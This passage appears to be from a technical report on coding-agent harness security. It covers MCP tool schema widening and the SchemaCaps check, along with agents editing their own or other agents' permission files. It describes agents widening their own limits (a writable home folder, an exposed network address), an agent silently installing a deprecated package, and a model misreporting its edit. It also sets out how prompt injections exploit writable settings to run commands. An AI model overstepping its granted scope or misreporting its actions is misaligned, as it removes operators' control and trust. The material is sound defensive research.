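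Forever Security concluded that there was "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because the agents had followed an instruction file as designed. Neither vendor commented, according to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code*, though both advise users to start agents in a project's own folder. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a related report that OpenAI did answer. NVIDIA's researchers had built a malicious software library that wrote an instruction file for Codex. OpenAI concluded that this added little to the risk of using a compromised library, which can already run code. That reasoning does not apply to the Downloads folder, because a text file from a web page cannot run anything until an agent reads it and acts on it.

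Sometimes an agent adds a questionable server with no attacker involved. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) covers research by Glow Labs into coding sessions in which agents installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers. A typical user asked for a GitHub server without naming a package. In 98% of the sessions, the agent appears to have recalled the abandoned package's name from its training data, and in the rest the user had asked for it. In one session, the agent looked the package up, learned that its owners had deprecated it, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

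The 98% shows where bad choices come from, but not how often agents make them, because Glow Labs looked only at sessions with an abandoned server. These users had asked for a tool, so they expected one to be added, but they had not agreed to software that nobody maintains. Glow Labs found four serious flaws in such servers, and the maintainers said the flaws would not be fixed. A harness could refuse deprecated packages or at least warn the operator. Until harness makers do this, an operator can attach a hook that checks each installation before it runs.

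### How passing text becomes a lasting setting

Text from a web page or a tool result normally disappears from the agent's input when the session ends. If the agent copies it into a file that the harness reads at startup, it loads again in later sessions. Text in a project's file loads whenever somebody opens that project, and text in a user's file can load in every project. Li and colleagues call this cross-scope escalation. They distinguish it from moving text into a higher-priority part of the model's input, although one piece of text can do both. In Forever Security's test, instructions from a single folder became a setting for the whole machine.

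The team identified 16 kinds of attack and 282 vulnerable sources of text across the twelve harnesses, and demonstrated working attacks on all twelve. These sources are places where hostile text can enter or persist, not separate bugs, and their count does not measure how often a model would obey the text. That all twelve harnesses were vulnerable suggests a common design problem more than a series of careless mistakes.

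A likely reason is that once the agent has saved a sentence from a web page in its notes, the harness treats it like a sentence the user wrote. A harness could record where saved text came from, or ask a person before the agent saves anything that will outlast the session. Li and colleagues reported their attacks to all the vendors and maintainers, and discussed loading fewer sources, filtering out hostile instructions and making the loading rules more transparent. Versions of Codex and Gemini CLI released since then mitigate the attacks.

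### A useful update

Suppose the mail supplier adds `search_mailbox` because customers asked for it. The tool works as described, and the data team would have welcomed it. If the harness gives it to the agent without notifying anyone, this is still a silent addition, because the definition depends on what the operator knew, not on the supplier's intent.

The harness cannot observe the supplier's intentions, so a helpful update falls in the same category as an attack. That may seem too strict, but a useful tool can also create a risk that its maker never considered. `search_mailbox` would let the reporting agent read emails from strangers, any of which could contain a prompt injection. The team knows that this agent also reads the company's sales figures, but the supplier has no reason to.

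A tool addition noted in the supplier's release history is still silent unless somebody on the team received the note. Advance agreement is harder to classify. If the team knowingly accepted any tools the supplier might add, somebody did ask the operator, so later additions are not silent. Clicking "trust" in a dialog that doesn't mention tools is not the same agreement.

The harness can withhold `search_mailbox` from the model, tell the team about it and run Friday's report with the tools already approved, rather than reject the update. This causes little disruption if the new tool only adds to the existing ones. If the supplier has replaced `send_report` with a differently named tool, the report will not go out until somebody approves the replacement, but the team will notice that the report is missing.

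## When a changed definition gives a tool more authority

The mail supplier could also deliver its next feature as an extra argument to `send_report` instead of a new tool. A harness that compares lists of tool names would miss this change. *Scope widening* is a change that makes an existing tool, permission rule or role permit something it previously did not. A change to a tool's program or its input schema can widen its scope, but the harness can usually see only the schema.

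Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands and work with files on the user's computer, made such a change in 2025. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool took a command and a time limit and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added `shell`, an optional argument naming the program that interprets the command. The release notes, *DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, present it as a convenience for people who switch between shells such as bash and PowerShell.

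Every old call still worked, but the new schema let the agent choose the shell and accepted any string, not just the names of known shells. An operator's rule about which commands an agent may run usually assumes a particular shell, because the same text can mean different things in different shells. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *SchemaCaps*, a paper accepted for a conference in February 2027, point out that such a rule no longer settles what may run once the agent picks the shell.

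### Compatibility and authority

Developers call a change *backward compatible* if every call that was valid before is still valid. That is a promise to existing users that nothing will break, and it leaves open whether the tool can now do more. Four possible changes to `send_report` show that the two questions are independent:

| Change | Are all old calls still valid? | Can the tool do more? |
|---|---|---|
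| The supplier adds an optional `cc` address | Yes | Yes |
| The supplier adds a required `archive` address | No | Yes |
| The supplier lowers the maximum length of a report | No | No |
| The supplier corrects a typo in the description | Yes | No |

The `cc` address is the awkward case because adding an optional argument is good engineering practice. It lets developers add a feature without breaking anything. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers and found that, by the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. They then simulated such changes, including new optional arguments, to test how agents handled them.

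In one test, a tool for finding train tickets gained two price filters. The user had not mentioned price, but GPT-5.4 set both filters to zero and found no trains. So a model may use a new argument even if neither the user nor an attacker has suggested it.

Tool arguments also determine more than they used to. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the changes in the standard's July revision, which removed sessions. A server that keeps state between calls now gives the model an identifier to pass back as an ordinary argument. The revision also begins to retire a feature for telling servers which folders to work in, with tool arguments as one suggested replacement.

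### How SchemaCaps compares two schemas

Ameur and colleagues propose a test called SchemaCaps for whether a new schema gives a tool more authority than the schema the user approved. The test compares the *effective value* of each argument in a given call. This is the value given in the call or, if the call omits the argument, the default that the schema declares. If the call omits the argument and the schema declares no default, the effective value is ⊥, a special symbol meaning that the server chooses the value.

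When a call omits an argument, its effect depends on the tool's default, which can change between versions. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, sent GitHub's MCP server a request to create a repository, giving only its name. Version 1.4 requested a private repository, while version 1.3 requested a public one. The newer version was safer here, so the danger was that a call written for version 1.4 would reach version 1.3, for example after an administrator rolled back an update.

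An *authority-bearing argument* is one whose value determines what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose identity the tool acts under, or how code runs. A recipient and a shell are authority-bearing, while a page number is not. The harness cannot reliably tell the two kinds apart by name, because the difference depends on what the tool does with the value. In SchemaCaps, the harness can keep its own list of harmless arguments, but it never accepts such labels from the server. It treats any argument missing from the list as authority-bearing. By default there is no list, so every argument counts as authority-bearing. The paper calls this label-free mode.

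An open schema, unlike a closed one, accepts fields it does not declare, and the server's program may act on them. SchemaCaps therefore treats "anything undeclared" as one more argument that can give the tool authority.

Let S be the approved schema, S′ the new one, and K the set of authority-bearing arguments, including the entry for undeclared fields. π_K[S] is the set of all combinations of effective values that the arguments in K can take in calls that S accepts. The change is *non-amplifying*, meaning that it adds no authority, if

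π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

Non-amplification means that every combination the new schema allows was already possible under the old one. Backward compatibility means that [S] ⊆ [S′], where S is the old schema, S′ is the new one, and [S] is the set of all calls that S accepts. Compatibility therefore prevents the supplier from removing calls that the old schema accepted, while non-amplification prevents it from adding authority.

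### A new destination for the report

The schema that the data team approved for `send_report` is closed and permits only the team's address as recipient. Suppose the supplier adds an optional `cc` field that accepts any address. The effective values change as follows:

| Argument | Approved schema | New schema |
|---|---|---|
| `recipient` | The team's address | The team's address |
| `cc` | ⊥ | ⊥ or any address |
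| Undeclared fields | None | None |

No call could contain a `cc` address under the approved schema, so the field's only effective value was ⊥. The new schema permits a call that copies the sales figures to a stranger, which was impossible before, so the condition fails and the harness should ask the team. Otherwise, the team's allow rule, which covers any use of `send_report`, would approve the call.

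The supplier could also add `cc` in two releases. The first opens the schema to undeclared fields without naming any, and the second names `cc`. A check that looked only at named arguments would report nothing new in either release. The first adds no named argument, and when the second arrives, the previous schema already accepts a field of any name, including `cc`.

SchemaCaps catches this at the first release, when the schema goes from allowing no undeclared fields to allowing any. If the team doesn't approve that release, the harness compares the second one with the schema the team had approved, and `cc` still counts as new. If the team approves the open schema, the harness will later accept `cc` without a new approval, because the team has already agreed to fields of any name. An approval screen would have to make that clear, since "now accepts additional fields" sounds like a technicality.

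### Linked arguments

Checking a tool's arguments one at a time can miss a widened permission if the schema restricts how their values can be combined. Suppose `send_report` can send either a full report or a summary, to either the team or the company's bank, but the schema allows only summaries to go to the bank. If the supplier drops that restriction, each argument accepts the same values as before, but the tool can now send the bank a full report.

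Ameur and colleagues give the example of a schema that requires an ID or a file path, so a call can omit one only if it includes the other. If a new version requires neither, a call can omit both and leave the server to select the target.

The formula covers these cases because it compares combinations of argument values. In practice, SchemaCaps checks each argument individually, which is safe only if the old schema allowed every combination of the individual values. The harness therefore looks for schema keywords that link arguments. If any affect authority-bearing arguments, it treats the answer as unknown and asks the user.

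That will probably happen more often. *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026) proposed the change that added linking keywords to MCP's official format for input schemas in July 2026. Before that, the format could only list a tool's arguments and mark which were required. One of the paper's examples is a tool that finds a resource by ID or by name. In label-free mode, SchemaCaps would ask about every later change to such a tool's schema, including harmless ones.

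### The re-approval rule

When a server publishes a changed definition, the harness goes through these checks in order and suspends the tool if one fails:

1. The server is the one the user approved.
2. The harness's own list has not relabelled an authority-bearing argument as harmless.
3. The server has not raised a risk hint, for example by no longer describing the tool as read-only.
4. If the input schema is the same as before, the harness accepts the definition and skips the remaining checks.
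5. The old schema does not link authority-bearing arguments, and the harness can resolve all its references.
6. No authority-bearing argument is new to a closed schema, newly optional, newly able to be empty, or different in its default, and no required argument or argument with a default has disappeared.
7. Every value that the new schema permits for such an argument was already permitted.

The harness hides a suspended tool from the model and blocks calls to it. The user can approve the new version, approve it with a tighter limit, or reject it. If a later release grants no more authority than the approved schema, the harness lifts the suspension automatically.

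The third check uses hints that an untrusted server could falsify. A hint that a tool is safe therefore proves nothing, but a hint that it is risky is still a sensible reason to ask the user, because the server's operator has little reason to exaggerate the risk.

A supplier might try to widen a tool's authority through many small changes. Ameur and colleagues used the proof checker Coq to prove that a series of accepted changes cannot add up to more authority than the user first approved. The proof assumes that each comparison is correct.

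Browsers have worked on a similar principle for years. According to Chrome for Developers' *Permission warning guidelines*, when an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the permission. Dunk (2023), in *Manifest 3 Permissions on Update*, explains that Chrome does this only if the change has a non-trivial effect on what the extension can do. AWS lets administrators check whether an updated access policy allows anything that the existing one did not. Chrome and AWS have the advantage of a fixed vocabulary of permissions, whereas any MCP supplier can invent an argument and give it any name. This is a good reason for SchemaCaps to treat unfamiliar arguments as authority-bearing, even though doing so leads to unnecessary questions.

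The next table shows when the harness would prompt the team under three rules. Pinning here means fingerprinting the whole definition. With a compatibility check, the harness prompts the team only when an old call would stop working.

| Change to `send_report` | Pinning | Compatibility check | SchemaCaps, label-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional `cc` address | Asks | Silent | Asks |
| Optional `priority` field | Asks | Silent | Asks |
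| Fewer permitted recipients | Asks | Asks | Silent |
| New description | Asks | Silent | Silent |
| Different program, same definition | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The team could avoid the question about `priority` by marking it as harmless in advance. But SchemaCaps does not flag new descriptions, which is a real weakness because a rug pull can work through the description alone. SchemaCaps is not designed to prevent such attacks, so a harness would need another check for descriptions.

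Ameur and colleagues tested the rules on a server with a `send_report` tool very similar to the data team's. The server's inbox contained an instruction to forward reports to an outside address. After the tool gained a `cc` field, the report went out under the compatibility check, while pinning and SchemaCaps both blocked it. In place of a model, they used a script that always obeyed the instruction. This is a fair test of the harness, because its decision depends only on the definitions and the calls, but it doesn't measure how often a real model would obey.

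They also ran the rules on the schemas from six real updates, without running the servers. Besides Desktop Commander's `shell`, the updates included a new address for delivering results in the web-scraping server Firecrawl and a new target project in a GitLab server. The compatibility check silently accepted all six, while pinning and SchemaCaps suspended them all.

### Mistakes in the checker and the rule

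The last check on the list tests whether one schema accepts every value that another accepts. SchemaCaps does this with an existing program called jsonsubschema. *Type Safety with JSON Subschema* (2019) reports that, on 8,548 pairs of schemas from real applications, the program returns no result for some pairs but is correct when it does return one.

Ameur and colleagues found that jsonsubschema can fail to detect that a new schema accepts values the old one rejected. They generated small artificial schemas for which they could work out the right answer by listing every possible value. In 314 pairs where the new schema accepted additional values, jsonsubschema missed the change 37 times. Correcting how it handles true-or-false arguments reduced the misses to nine, and a random search for counterexamples caught those nine. A random search can still miss a rare counterexample, particularly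 in larger schemas.

When the program declines to answer, the harness asks the user. The paper says that comparing schemas is undecidable in general, meaning that no program could answer every case, but this is too strong for standard schemas. *JSON Schema Inclusion through Refutational Normalization* (Baazizi, Ghelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as EXPTIME-complete, so a program can always find the answer but may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the schemas. Its algorithm is complete for nearly all of the older JSON Schema standard and much faster than earlier complete ones, so a future harness may need to ask the user less often.

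Ameur and colleagues tested the rule on 600 artificial changes, of which 330 added authority. The version that the conference's reviewers saw accepted 27 of those 330 without requiring approval. In 24 cases, the change removed a required argument, or one with a default, from a closed schema. Removing an argument can add authority. For example, if the supplier removed `recipient` from `send_report`, the schema would no longer fix the recipient, and the server would choose it. In the other three cases, the old schema accepted undeclared fields of a certain type, and the new one declared a field with a wider range.

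The corrected rule missed none of the 330 widenings, and none of the 333 in a second set, but it also flagged 123 of the 270 harmless changes. The researchers' automatic test on real servers could not have revealed the problem with removed arguments, because it had the same flaw as the original rule. The researchers also chose the kinds of change in the artificial tests themselves, so the corrected rule may have other gaps that nobody has thought to test for.

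### Changes in 39 real servers

To find out how often widening happens, Ameur and colleagues installed old releases of MCP servers and requested each one's tool list. They used the official reference servers and the 15 most downloaded third-party servers on npm that would return a list without a real account. They got lists from 604 releases, which covered 39 servers and dated from January 2025 to September 2026.

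Between one release and the next, 1,197 input schemas changed. Of these, 580 changed in a backward-compatible way, and 412 of those changes widened something. The count of 412 comes from label-free mode, so it includes harmless additions, such as a higher limit on the number of results. The most common kinds were new fields in closed schemas (167 changes), a wider range of permitted values for an argument (134) and closed schemas opened to undeclared fields (129). One change can be of more than one kind.

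At least 76 of the compatible changes added or widened an authority-bearing argument. The researchers first flagged 84 changes by argument name. Two of them then labelled a set of arguments by hand, and the third settled their disagreements. They confirmed 66 of the flagged changes and found ten more that had not been flagged. The true number may be higher, because they looked for missed changes only among newly added arguments. Argument names were a poor guide, since a quarter of the flagged arguments were harmless and at most 60% of the authority-bearing ones were flagged.

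The 84 flagged changes came from six servers, none of them official, and two of those servers accounted for 62. One, which automates mobile phones, added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. The other, which tracks errors, added an argument for a regional web address to 15 tools. These changes show that some popular servers widen their tools in compatible updates, but the sample can't be used to estimate a rate for MCP servers in general. It was not random, and it left out servers that suppliers run remotely, like the data team's mail server.

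### The number of questions

The same data shows how often each rule would have asked a user who had all 39 servers to approve an existing tool again:

| Rule | Re-approvals |
|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 |
| Pin the input schema only | 1,197 |
| SchemaCaps, label-free | 645 |
| Compatibility check | 617 |
| SchemaCaps, with labels guessed from names | 413 |

SchemaCaps and the compatibility check trigger almost the same number of questions, but about different changes. The compatibility check triggers questions about the 617 changes that break an old call, including more than 300 that only narrow a tool, but none about the 412 that widen a tool without breaking old calls. SchemaCaps triggers questions about all 412, but not about most changes that only narrow a tool. Guessing labels from names avoids another 232 questions, but that does not seem worth the risk given how many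 authority-bearing arguments it missed.

Pinning is simpler, and a mistake in a schema comparison cannot defeat it. It also covers descriptions, and 807 of its 2,004 questions concerned changes to descriptions or titles alone. A harness that combined SchemaCaps with a fingerprint of those texts would ask at least about 1,450 questions. That is at most about a quarter fewer than pinning everything, a much smaller reduction than SchemaCaps achieves alone, with 645 questions.

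Under any of these rules, users would also have to approve 907 newly added tools. In label-free mode, ten servers like those in the sample would produce about eight questions a month about existing tools and eleven about new ones. These figures are probably too low, because the study used at most 20 releases of each server. A harness could group questions, so that a user would answer once about the 37 phone tools that gained the same two arguments. Ameur and colleagues did not test their rule on users, and they warn that 645 questions in 21 months could still lead people to approve without reading.

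### What current software does

On 30 September 2026, Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products to see what happens when an approved tool's schema widens. Three of the products are software development kits (SDKs), libraries that developers use to build harnesses, and one, mcp-scan, is a security scanner. For the products they ran, they built a server that changed a file-reading tool during a session. The change removed the tool's restriction to a safe folder and added an argument for a web address, but kept its name and description the same.

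| Product | Evidence | Response to a wider schema |
|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK | Ran it | Uses the new schema without asking |
| MCP Python SDK | Ran it | Uses the new schema without asking |
| Vercel AI SDK | Ran it | Silent by default; an optional check reports any change |
| VS Code | Read the source code | Keeps the earlier approval |
| Claude Code | Read the documentation | Refreshes the tool list; rules match tool names |
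| mcp-scan | Ran it | No warning, because it compares only descriptions |
| Claude Desktop | Read the documentation | Not determinable |
| Cursor | Read the documentation | Not determinable |

None of the six products with a known response asks the user again because a schema has widened. Claude Desktop and Cursor may have a check, but both are closed products and their documentation does not describe what happens when a tool changes. The result for Claude Code is less certain than the others because the software may behave differently from its documentation.

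SDKs differ somewhat from finished products because a developer can add a check on top of them. According to its source code, reproduced by Socket, Vercel's optional check fingerprints each tool's description, input schema and title, but leaves the application to store the fingerprints and decide how to respond to a change. By contrast, the developer of mcp-scan removed description fingerprinting from the tool in version 0.4.6.

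VS Code prompts the user again when a server's configuration changes, but the mail supplier can add `cc` to `send_report` without changing that configuration, so the addition would not trigger this prompt.

### Different behaviour under the same schema

Comparing schemas can't detect a change in a server's code. Kim and Kang found an example in DBHub, a server for working with databases. Version 0.22.2 let a call change a database even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 blocked the same call. The tool's definition was identical in both versions. An operator who went back to the older version would lose the protection, and none of the rules in this section would flag the change.

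Ameur and colleagues got the same result in their own demonstration: a behaviour change behind an identical schema succeeded under all the rules. Detecting such a change requires evidence about the program itself. Pinning has a small advantage when a supplier changes the program and the definition in the same release. If the new definition only narrows the tool or rewords its description, pinning prompts the user to review the tool again, while SchemaCaps accepts the update silently.

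## Permission files that the agent can write

An agent can also change its own permission rules. The data team lets the reporting agent write to the project folder because it drafts its report there. The settings file with the team's rules is in the same folder. If the harness treats that file like any other, the agent can delete the rule that denies it access to the secrets file. Checking deny rules first does not help once that rule has been deleted.

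In *self-widening*, an agent extends its own limits. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) describes a case with no attacker. A user asked an agent to create a file, but the agent had no permission to write in the user's home folder. It added the home folder to its own list of writable places and then created the file. This left the agent able to write anywhere in the home folder, although the user had wanted only one file.

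Such an edit also undermines the operator's earlier approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the approved scope no longer describes the agent that makes the next call. One remedy it discusses is to tie the agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its whole configuration, including the system prompt, tool list and memory. Any change would then invalidate the credentials until somebody authorised the agent again. Pinning the agent itself in this way could be tiresome, since its memory changes all the time.

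### Abilities, limits and the check itself

The simplest protection would be to keep the agent away from all its settings. But people like being able to tell an agent to turn on a tool or run a job on a different day. Hossain and Mahmud therefore sort settings into three classes, and let the agent change only the first:

| Class | What it settles | Examples | May the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
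| Capability | What the agent can do | Enabled tools, schedules, model settings | Yes |
| Scope | Where the agent may act and who may reach it | Writable folders, permitted senders, network address, the source of the access token | No |
| Gate | How the harness enforces the limits | Forbidden commands, the block on writing after the agent reads untrusted content | No |

Under this scheme, the reporting agent could move its report from Friday to Thursday, but it could not add a writable folder. Without that limit on scope, the agent could also extend its list of permitted senders, and the author of a message it was reading could use that message to persuade it to do so.

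Some settings, such as turning on a shell, are hard to classify as either capability or gate settings. A shell is one more tool, but it can also run a command that rewrites the settings file, so an agent that turns one on may gain control of all its other limits. Hossain and Mahmud still class it as a capability, and warn that anyone who relies on their protection must not give the agent a shell. It would be more consistent to treat a shell as a gate setting unless a sandbox blocks its access to the settings file.

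The model provider's address is also a sensitive setting, though it looks like an ordinary one, because whoever runs the server at that address receives everything the agent reads. Hossain and Mahmud left it off their original list of protected settings and added it in October 2026. Codex also restricts it. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex ignores provider addresses and telemetry settings in a project's file and accepts them only from the user's own configuration.

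Letting an agent tighten its own limits can be unsafe because software cannot always tell a tighter value from a looser one. For example, an agent could replace five writable folders with the one folder that contains them all, which shortens the list but widens the permission. Hossain and Mahmud's check therefore rejects every new value for five of the six settings it protects. The sixth setting controls writing after the agent reads untrusted content, and the check rejects only the value that turns this protection off.

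### Copilot and the review that came too late

In 2025, GitHub Copilot, a coding agent in VS Code, could create and change files in the open project without asking. These included the project's settings file, where one setting turned off all confirmations, including those for shell commands. Copilot's design lacked a confirmation step for edits to this file. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how a prompt injection in a source file or web page could exploit this to run commands on the developer's machine.

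Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and two other researchers found it independently. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it in its August updates. The official record, reproduced in Debian's *CVE-2025-53773*, classifies the flaw as command injection, a category for programs that fail to neutralise special characters in a command. That category describes the result better than the cause, so someone searching vulnerability records for writable permission files could easily miss this one.

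VS Code showed users each edit and let them keep or undo it, but this offered little protection because a change to a settings file could take effect before they reviewed it. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the agent saved each edit to disk before the user saw it, and that VS Code reloaded its settings files whenever they changed. In GitHub's test, Copilot changed the command that starts a tool server, and the new program opened before the researcher could review the edit.

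According to GitHub, VS Code fixed the problem by stopping the agent from editing files outside the open project and by asking for confirmation before edits to sensitive files, such as configuration files. GitHub (2025) announced the confirmation step for all users in September, with version 1.104.

Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* describes gaps in the confirmation. The confirmation covers supported edits, but a shell command or another tool may still change the file, and modes that approve actions automatically can skip the confirmation. Anthropic lists Claude Code's settings folder among its protected paths, but Claude Code's most permissive mode also skips the prompts for those paths. A user who switches to such a mode to avoid interruptions probably isn't thinking about the permission file.

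### Two repairs to Roo Code

Roo Code, another coding agent for VS Code, lets users approve all file writes in advance. Tenable's *CVE-2025-53098* describes a flaw that affected users who had done so. Someone who could get a prompt to the agent could have it write a command into its tool server settings, and the command would then run. Version 3.20.3 fixed this by requiring a separate approval for automatic writes to Roo Code's own configuration files.

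That left the editor's configuration files unprotected. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53536* (2025), if the user had approved writes in advance, the agent could write to VS Code's settings without asking. One of those settings specifies the program that checks PHP code for errors, so changing it could make the editor start a different program. INCIBE rates this flaw 8.1 out of 10, and version 3.22.6 fixed it.

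The PHP setting does not fit neatly into any of the three classes. It belongs to the editor, and its author had no reason to think about agents. It is dangerous because its value determines which program runs, just as an authority-bearing argument can determine how a tool runs code. A list of protected settings must therefore include settings in other programs that the agent can reach.

### Eight coding agents in one study

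In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight coding agents and reported 15 security issues. They ran commands of their choice in five of the agents without the user's approval. They withheld the products' names because vendors were still working on the reports.

Two of the agents kept critical settings in project files that they could overwrite. One stored the setting that controls whether it asks for approval, a flaw that closely resembles Copilot's. The other stored the commands that start its tool servers. Someone else had already reported each problem to the vendor, which suggests that the fault is easy to find.

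A third agent could bypass approval without editing a file. Its model marked each tool call as requiring approval or not, and the harness accepted that label, so a prompt injection could change the label to avoid approval. The fix is to have the harness determine which calls require approval. Lee and colleagues found a related problem with extensions, which are editor add-ons that can supply tools. One agent let each extension set whether its own tools required approval, and seven of the ten most installed extensions with tools did not require any.

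Moving the permission file out of the project folder is a partial remedy at best. Lee and colleagues report that all but one of the agents mishandled symbolic links, which are entries in one folder that point to a file elsewhere. An agent could follow such a link out of the project while its harness still treated it as inside. Their broader recommendations include a separate program that checks each tool call against fixed policies, and a sandbox around the agent.

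Some vendors told Lee and colleagues that other reported behaviour was intended. As with the workspace-trust argument, the two sides disagreed about where a product's responsibility starts. The vendors' rules excluded attacks in which the user takes the first step, for example by asking the agent to read a web page. The researchers object that searching the web and copying a repository are normal things for a user to do.

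### One agent editing another's settings

After reports like these, vendors began to stop agents from changing their own settings without permission. But many developers run several agents on the same code, sometimes so that one can review another's work. Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* shows that Copilot could still write to Claude Code's settings. If a prompt injection made Copilot add a tool server there, the attacker's program would run the next time the developer opened Claude Code. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings.

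Each harness protected its own files but treated the other agent's settings as ordinary text. In *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, Willison (2025) notes that this reopens a security hole that sensible agents had closed. He decided to start running such tools in a locked-down container.

The harness that reads a permission file may also be unable to tell that an agent changed it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies allow rules from a project's personal settings file without the trust dialog as long as version control does not track the file, because it treats the file as the user's own. A rule written there by another agent would look like the user's.

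Rehberger recommends isolating each agent's configuration from the others and having agents propose changes before saving them. A more modest measure is to ask the user before an agent writes to any file or folder whose name begins with a dot, where many programs keep their settings. This would be simple to build and would not require knowing every other vendor's file names, but it would miss instruction files such as AGENTS.md.

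Microsoft judged the report not severe enough to need an immediate security fix, but said it might improve its protections. For Microsoft, the harm happens in a competitor's product, but the user is left with a file that neither vendor is checking.

### An experiment with ordinary requests

All of these cases require an attacker or a researcher acting as one. Hossain and Mahmud measured how often a model widens its own limits during everyday work. They used their own agent software, Dispach, which describes each agent in a single file and gives the agent a tool for changing that file. The tool saves valid changes without anyone's approval.

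Their defence, which they call a *containment floor*, is a check inside this tool. Ordinary program code, with no model involved, blocks the agent from changing any of the six protected settings. It blocks the change even when the owner asks for it, because the tool cannot distinguish the owner's request from one in a stranger's message. An owner who wants the change has to edit the file by hand. The tool also blocks changes to any setting not on a list of changeable ones, so the agent cannot change a new setting until a developer adds it to the list.

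They wrote eighteen requests. Six described a goal whose shortest solution was to change a protected setting, but did not name the setting. In one, the owner wanted to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi. Six others asked for a protected change directly, and the last six were controls asking for harmless changes that should succeed. Every request told the agent that it could change its settings.

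They ran these requests under six conditions:

- no protection
- a system prompt that forbade changes to the six settings by name
- a system prompt that forbade the six effects without naming any setting
- both prohibitions together
- the write-time check, with tool descriptions that did not mention it
- the write-time check, with the product's normal descriptions, which name the protected settings

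Hossain and Mahmud counted attempted changes separately from saved ones, because a count of zero saved harmful changes can mean either that the safeguard blocked every attempt or that there were no attempts. In another test of their software, the agent read six hostile web pages and attempted no harmful changes, so the safeguard never ran. In the main experiment, they took attempts from the tool's inputs and saved changes from the file, rather than relying on the model's own account. In one case, the model told the user the opposite of what the file showed. They confirmed beforehand that an unprotected tool could save all six settings.

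The main model, gpt-5.6-luna with reasoning switched off, handled each request six times in most conditions. With no protection, it saved a protected value in 25 of 72 cases (35%, 95% confidence interval 25% to 46%). It most often changed the agent's network address. On the wifi request, it opened the agent to other machines on the network in five of six attempts.

| Protection | Saved when the request described a goal | Saved when the request named the change |
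|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Both prompts | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Write-time check, neutral descriptions | 0 of 36 (3 attempted) | 0 of 36 (23 attempted) |
| Write-time check, normal descriptions | 0 of 35 (none attempted) | 0 of 36 (25 attempted) |

Each prompt worked only on requests worded in the same terms. The prompt that listed the settings stopped every request that named a setting, but made no clear difference when the user described a goal. The prompt that listed the effects did the reverse. In the run that tested both prompts together, 4 of 36 cases still ended in a saved change, compared with 12 of 36 with no protection. Hossain and Mahmud conclude that the model compares a prohibition with the wording of the request, not with the effect of the change.

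An operator who tests a prompt with requests that repeat its wording would get a perfect result but learn very little. For example, the data team might write "never change the permission rules" and test it by asking the agent to change a permission rule. The agent would refuse, but it could still change a rule when a colleague later asks it to "stop getting stuck on Fridays".

The researchers also tested a much smaller model, llama3.2:3b, which saved a protected value in 7 of 12 cases without protection. The prompt naming the settings did not help. With the write-time check, neither model saved a protected value in any of 167 cases, although they attempted a protected change in 65 of them. The code should block every such change, so the 65 attempts are more informative than the zero result. They show that the check was needed and that it ran.

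The check did not make the agent noticeably worse at permitted changes. The main model completed 42 of 67 harmless control tasks (63%) with the check and 21 of 36 (58%) without it. Many of the failures happened because the model did not find the right setting. The check does make some changes less convenient for the owner. On the wifi request, one agent turned on remote access, left it reachable only from its own machine, and explained that it could not change the address from a conversation.

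### Obedience and intent

The details of these results suggest that the models were following instructions rather than trying to escape their limits. On the requests that described a goal, each protected change did what the user had literally asked for, and widening the limit was the shortest way to do it. In preliminary runs, when the requests did not mention that the agent could change its settings, the main model left them alone, as instructed in the tool's description. The original incident with the home folder did not recur in 24 attempts by that model.

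The headline figure may overstate unauthorised changes, because in 17 of the 25 cases the user had asked for the protected change directly. If that user was the owner, the change was hardly unauthorised, even though the check would refuse it. The 8 of 36 cases (22%) in which nobody named the change are a better measure of how often an agent widens its own permissions without the user knowingly approving it.

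Even there, the user arguably gave implicit consent, since connecting from a laptop requires the agent to accept connections from other machines. But the new address makes the agent reachable from the whole local network, and the user had mentioned only one laptop. The agent treated a general permission to change its settings as permission to allow this wider access.

The operator loses the limit whether the agent widens its own permissions out of obedience or for some other reason. Because the agent obeys, a stranger may not need a clever prompt injection, and a plain request for a reasonable-sounding result may be enough. Training the model to resist bad intentions would not obviously help, since such a request contains none.

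### Limits of the experiment and the check

The experiment has only six wordings for each type of request. Repeated runs of the same request tend to give similar results, so Hossain and Mahmud put the effective sample size per type closer to six than to 36. The differences in how the prompts failed are large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages could change with other requests.

Only gpt-5.6-luna was run more than once. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each handled the requests once without protection and once with the check. Without protection, Haiku saved a protected value in 5 of 11 cases and Sonnet in 8 of 11. With the check, they made 15 attempts to save one but saved none in 24 cases. None of the main runs used a model that reasons before acting. Such a model might notice the side effect of a change, or it might find more ways to achieve the user's goal.

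The software also had a bug during all of these runs. After the model's first tool call, the software placed the user's message after the calls the model had made in response to it. Some of the Claude models' replies included the claim that the change predated the user's request. The bug did not affect the first call in each case but could have affected later attempts. The researchers fixed it on 21 October 2026 and say some counts may change when they repeat the tests.

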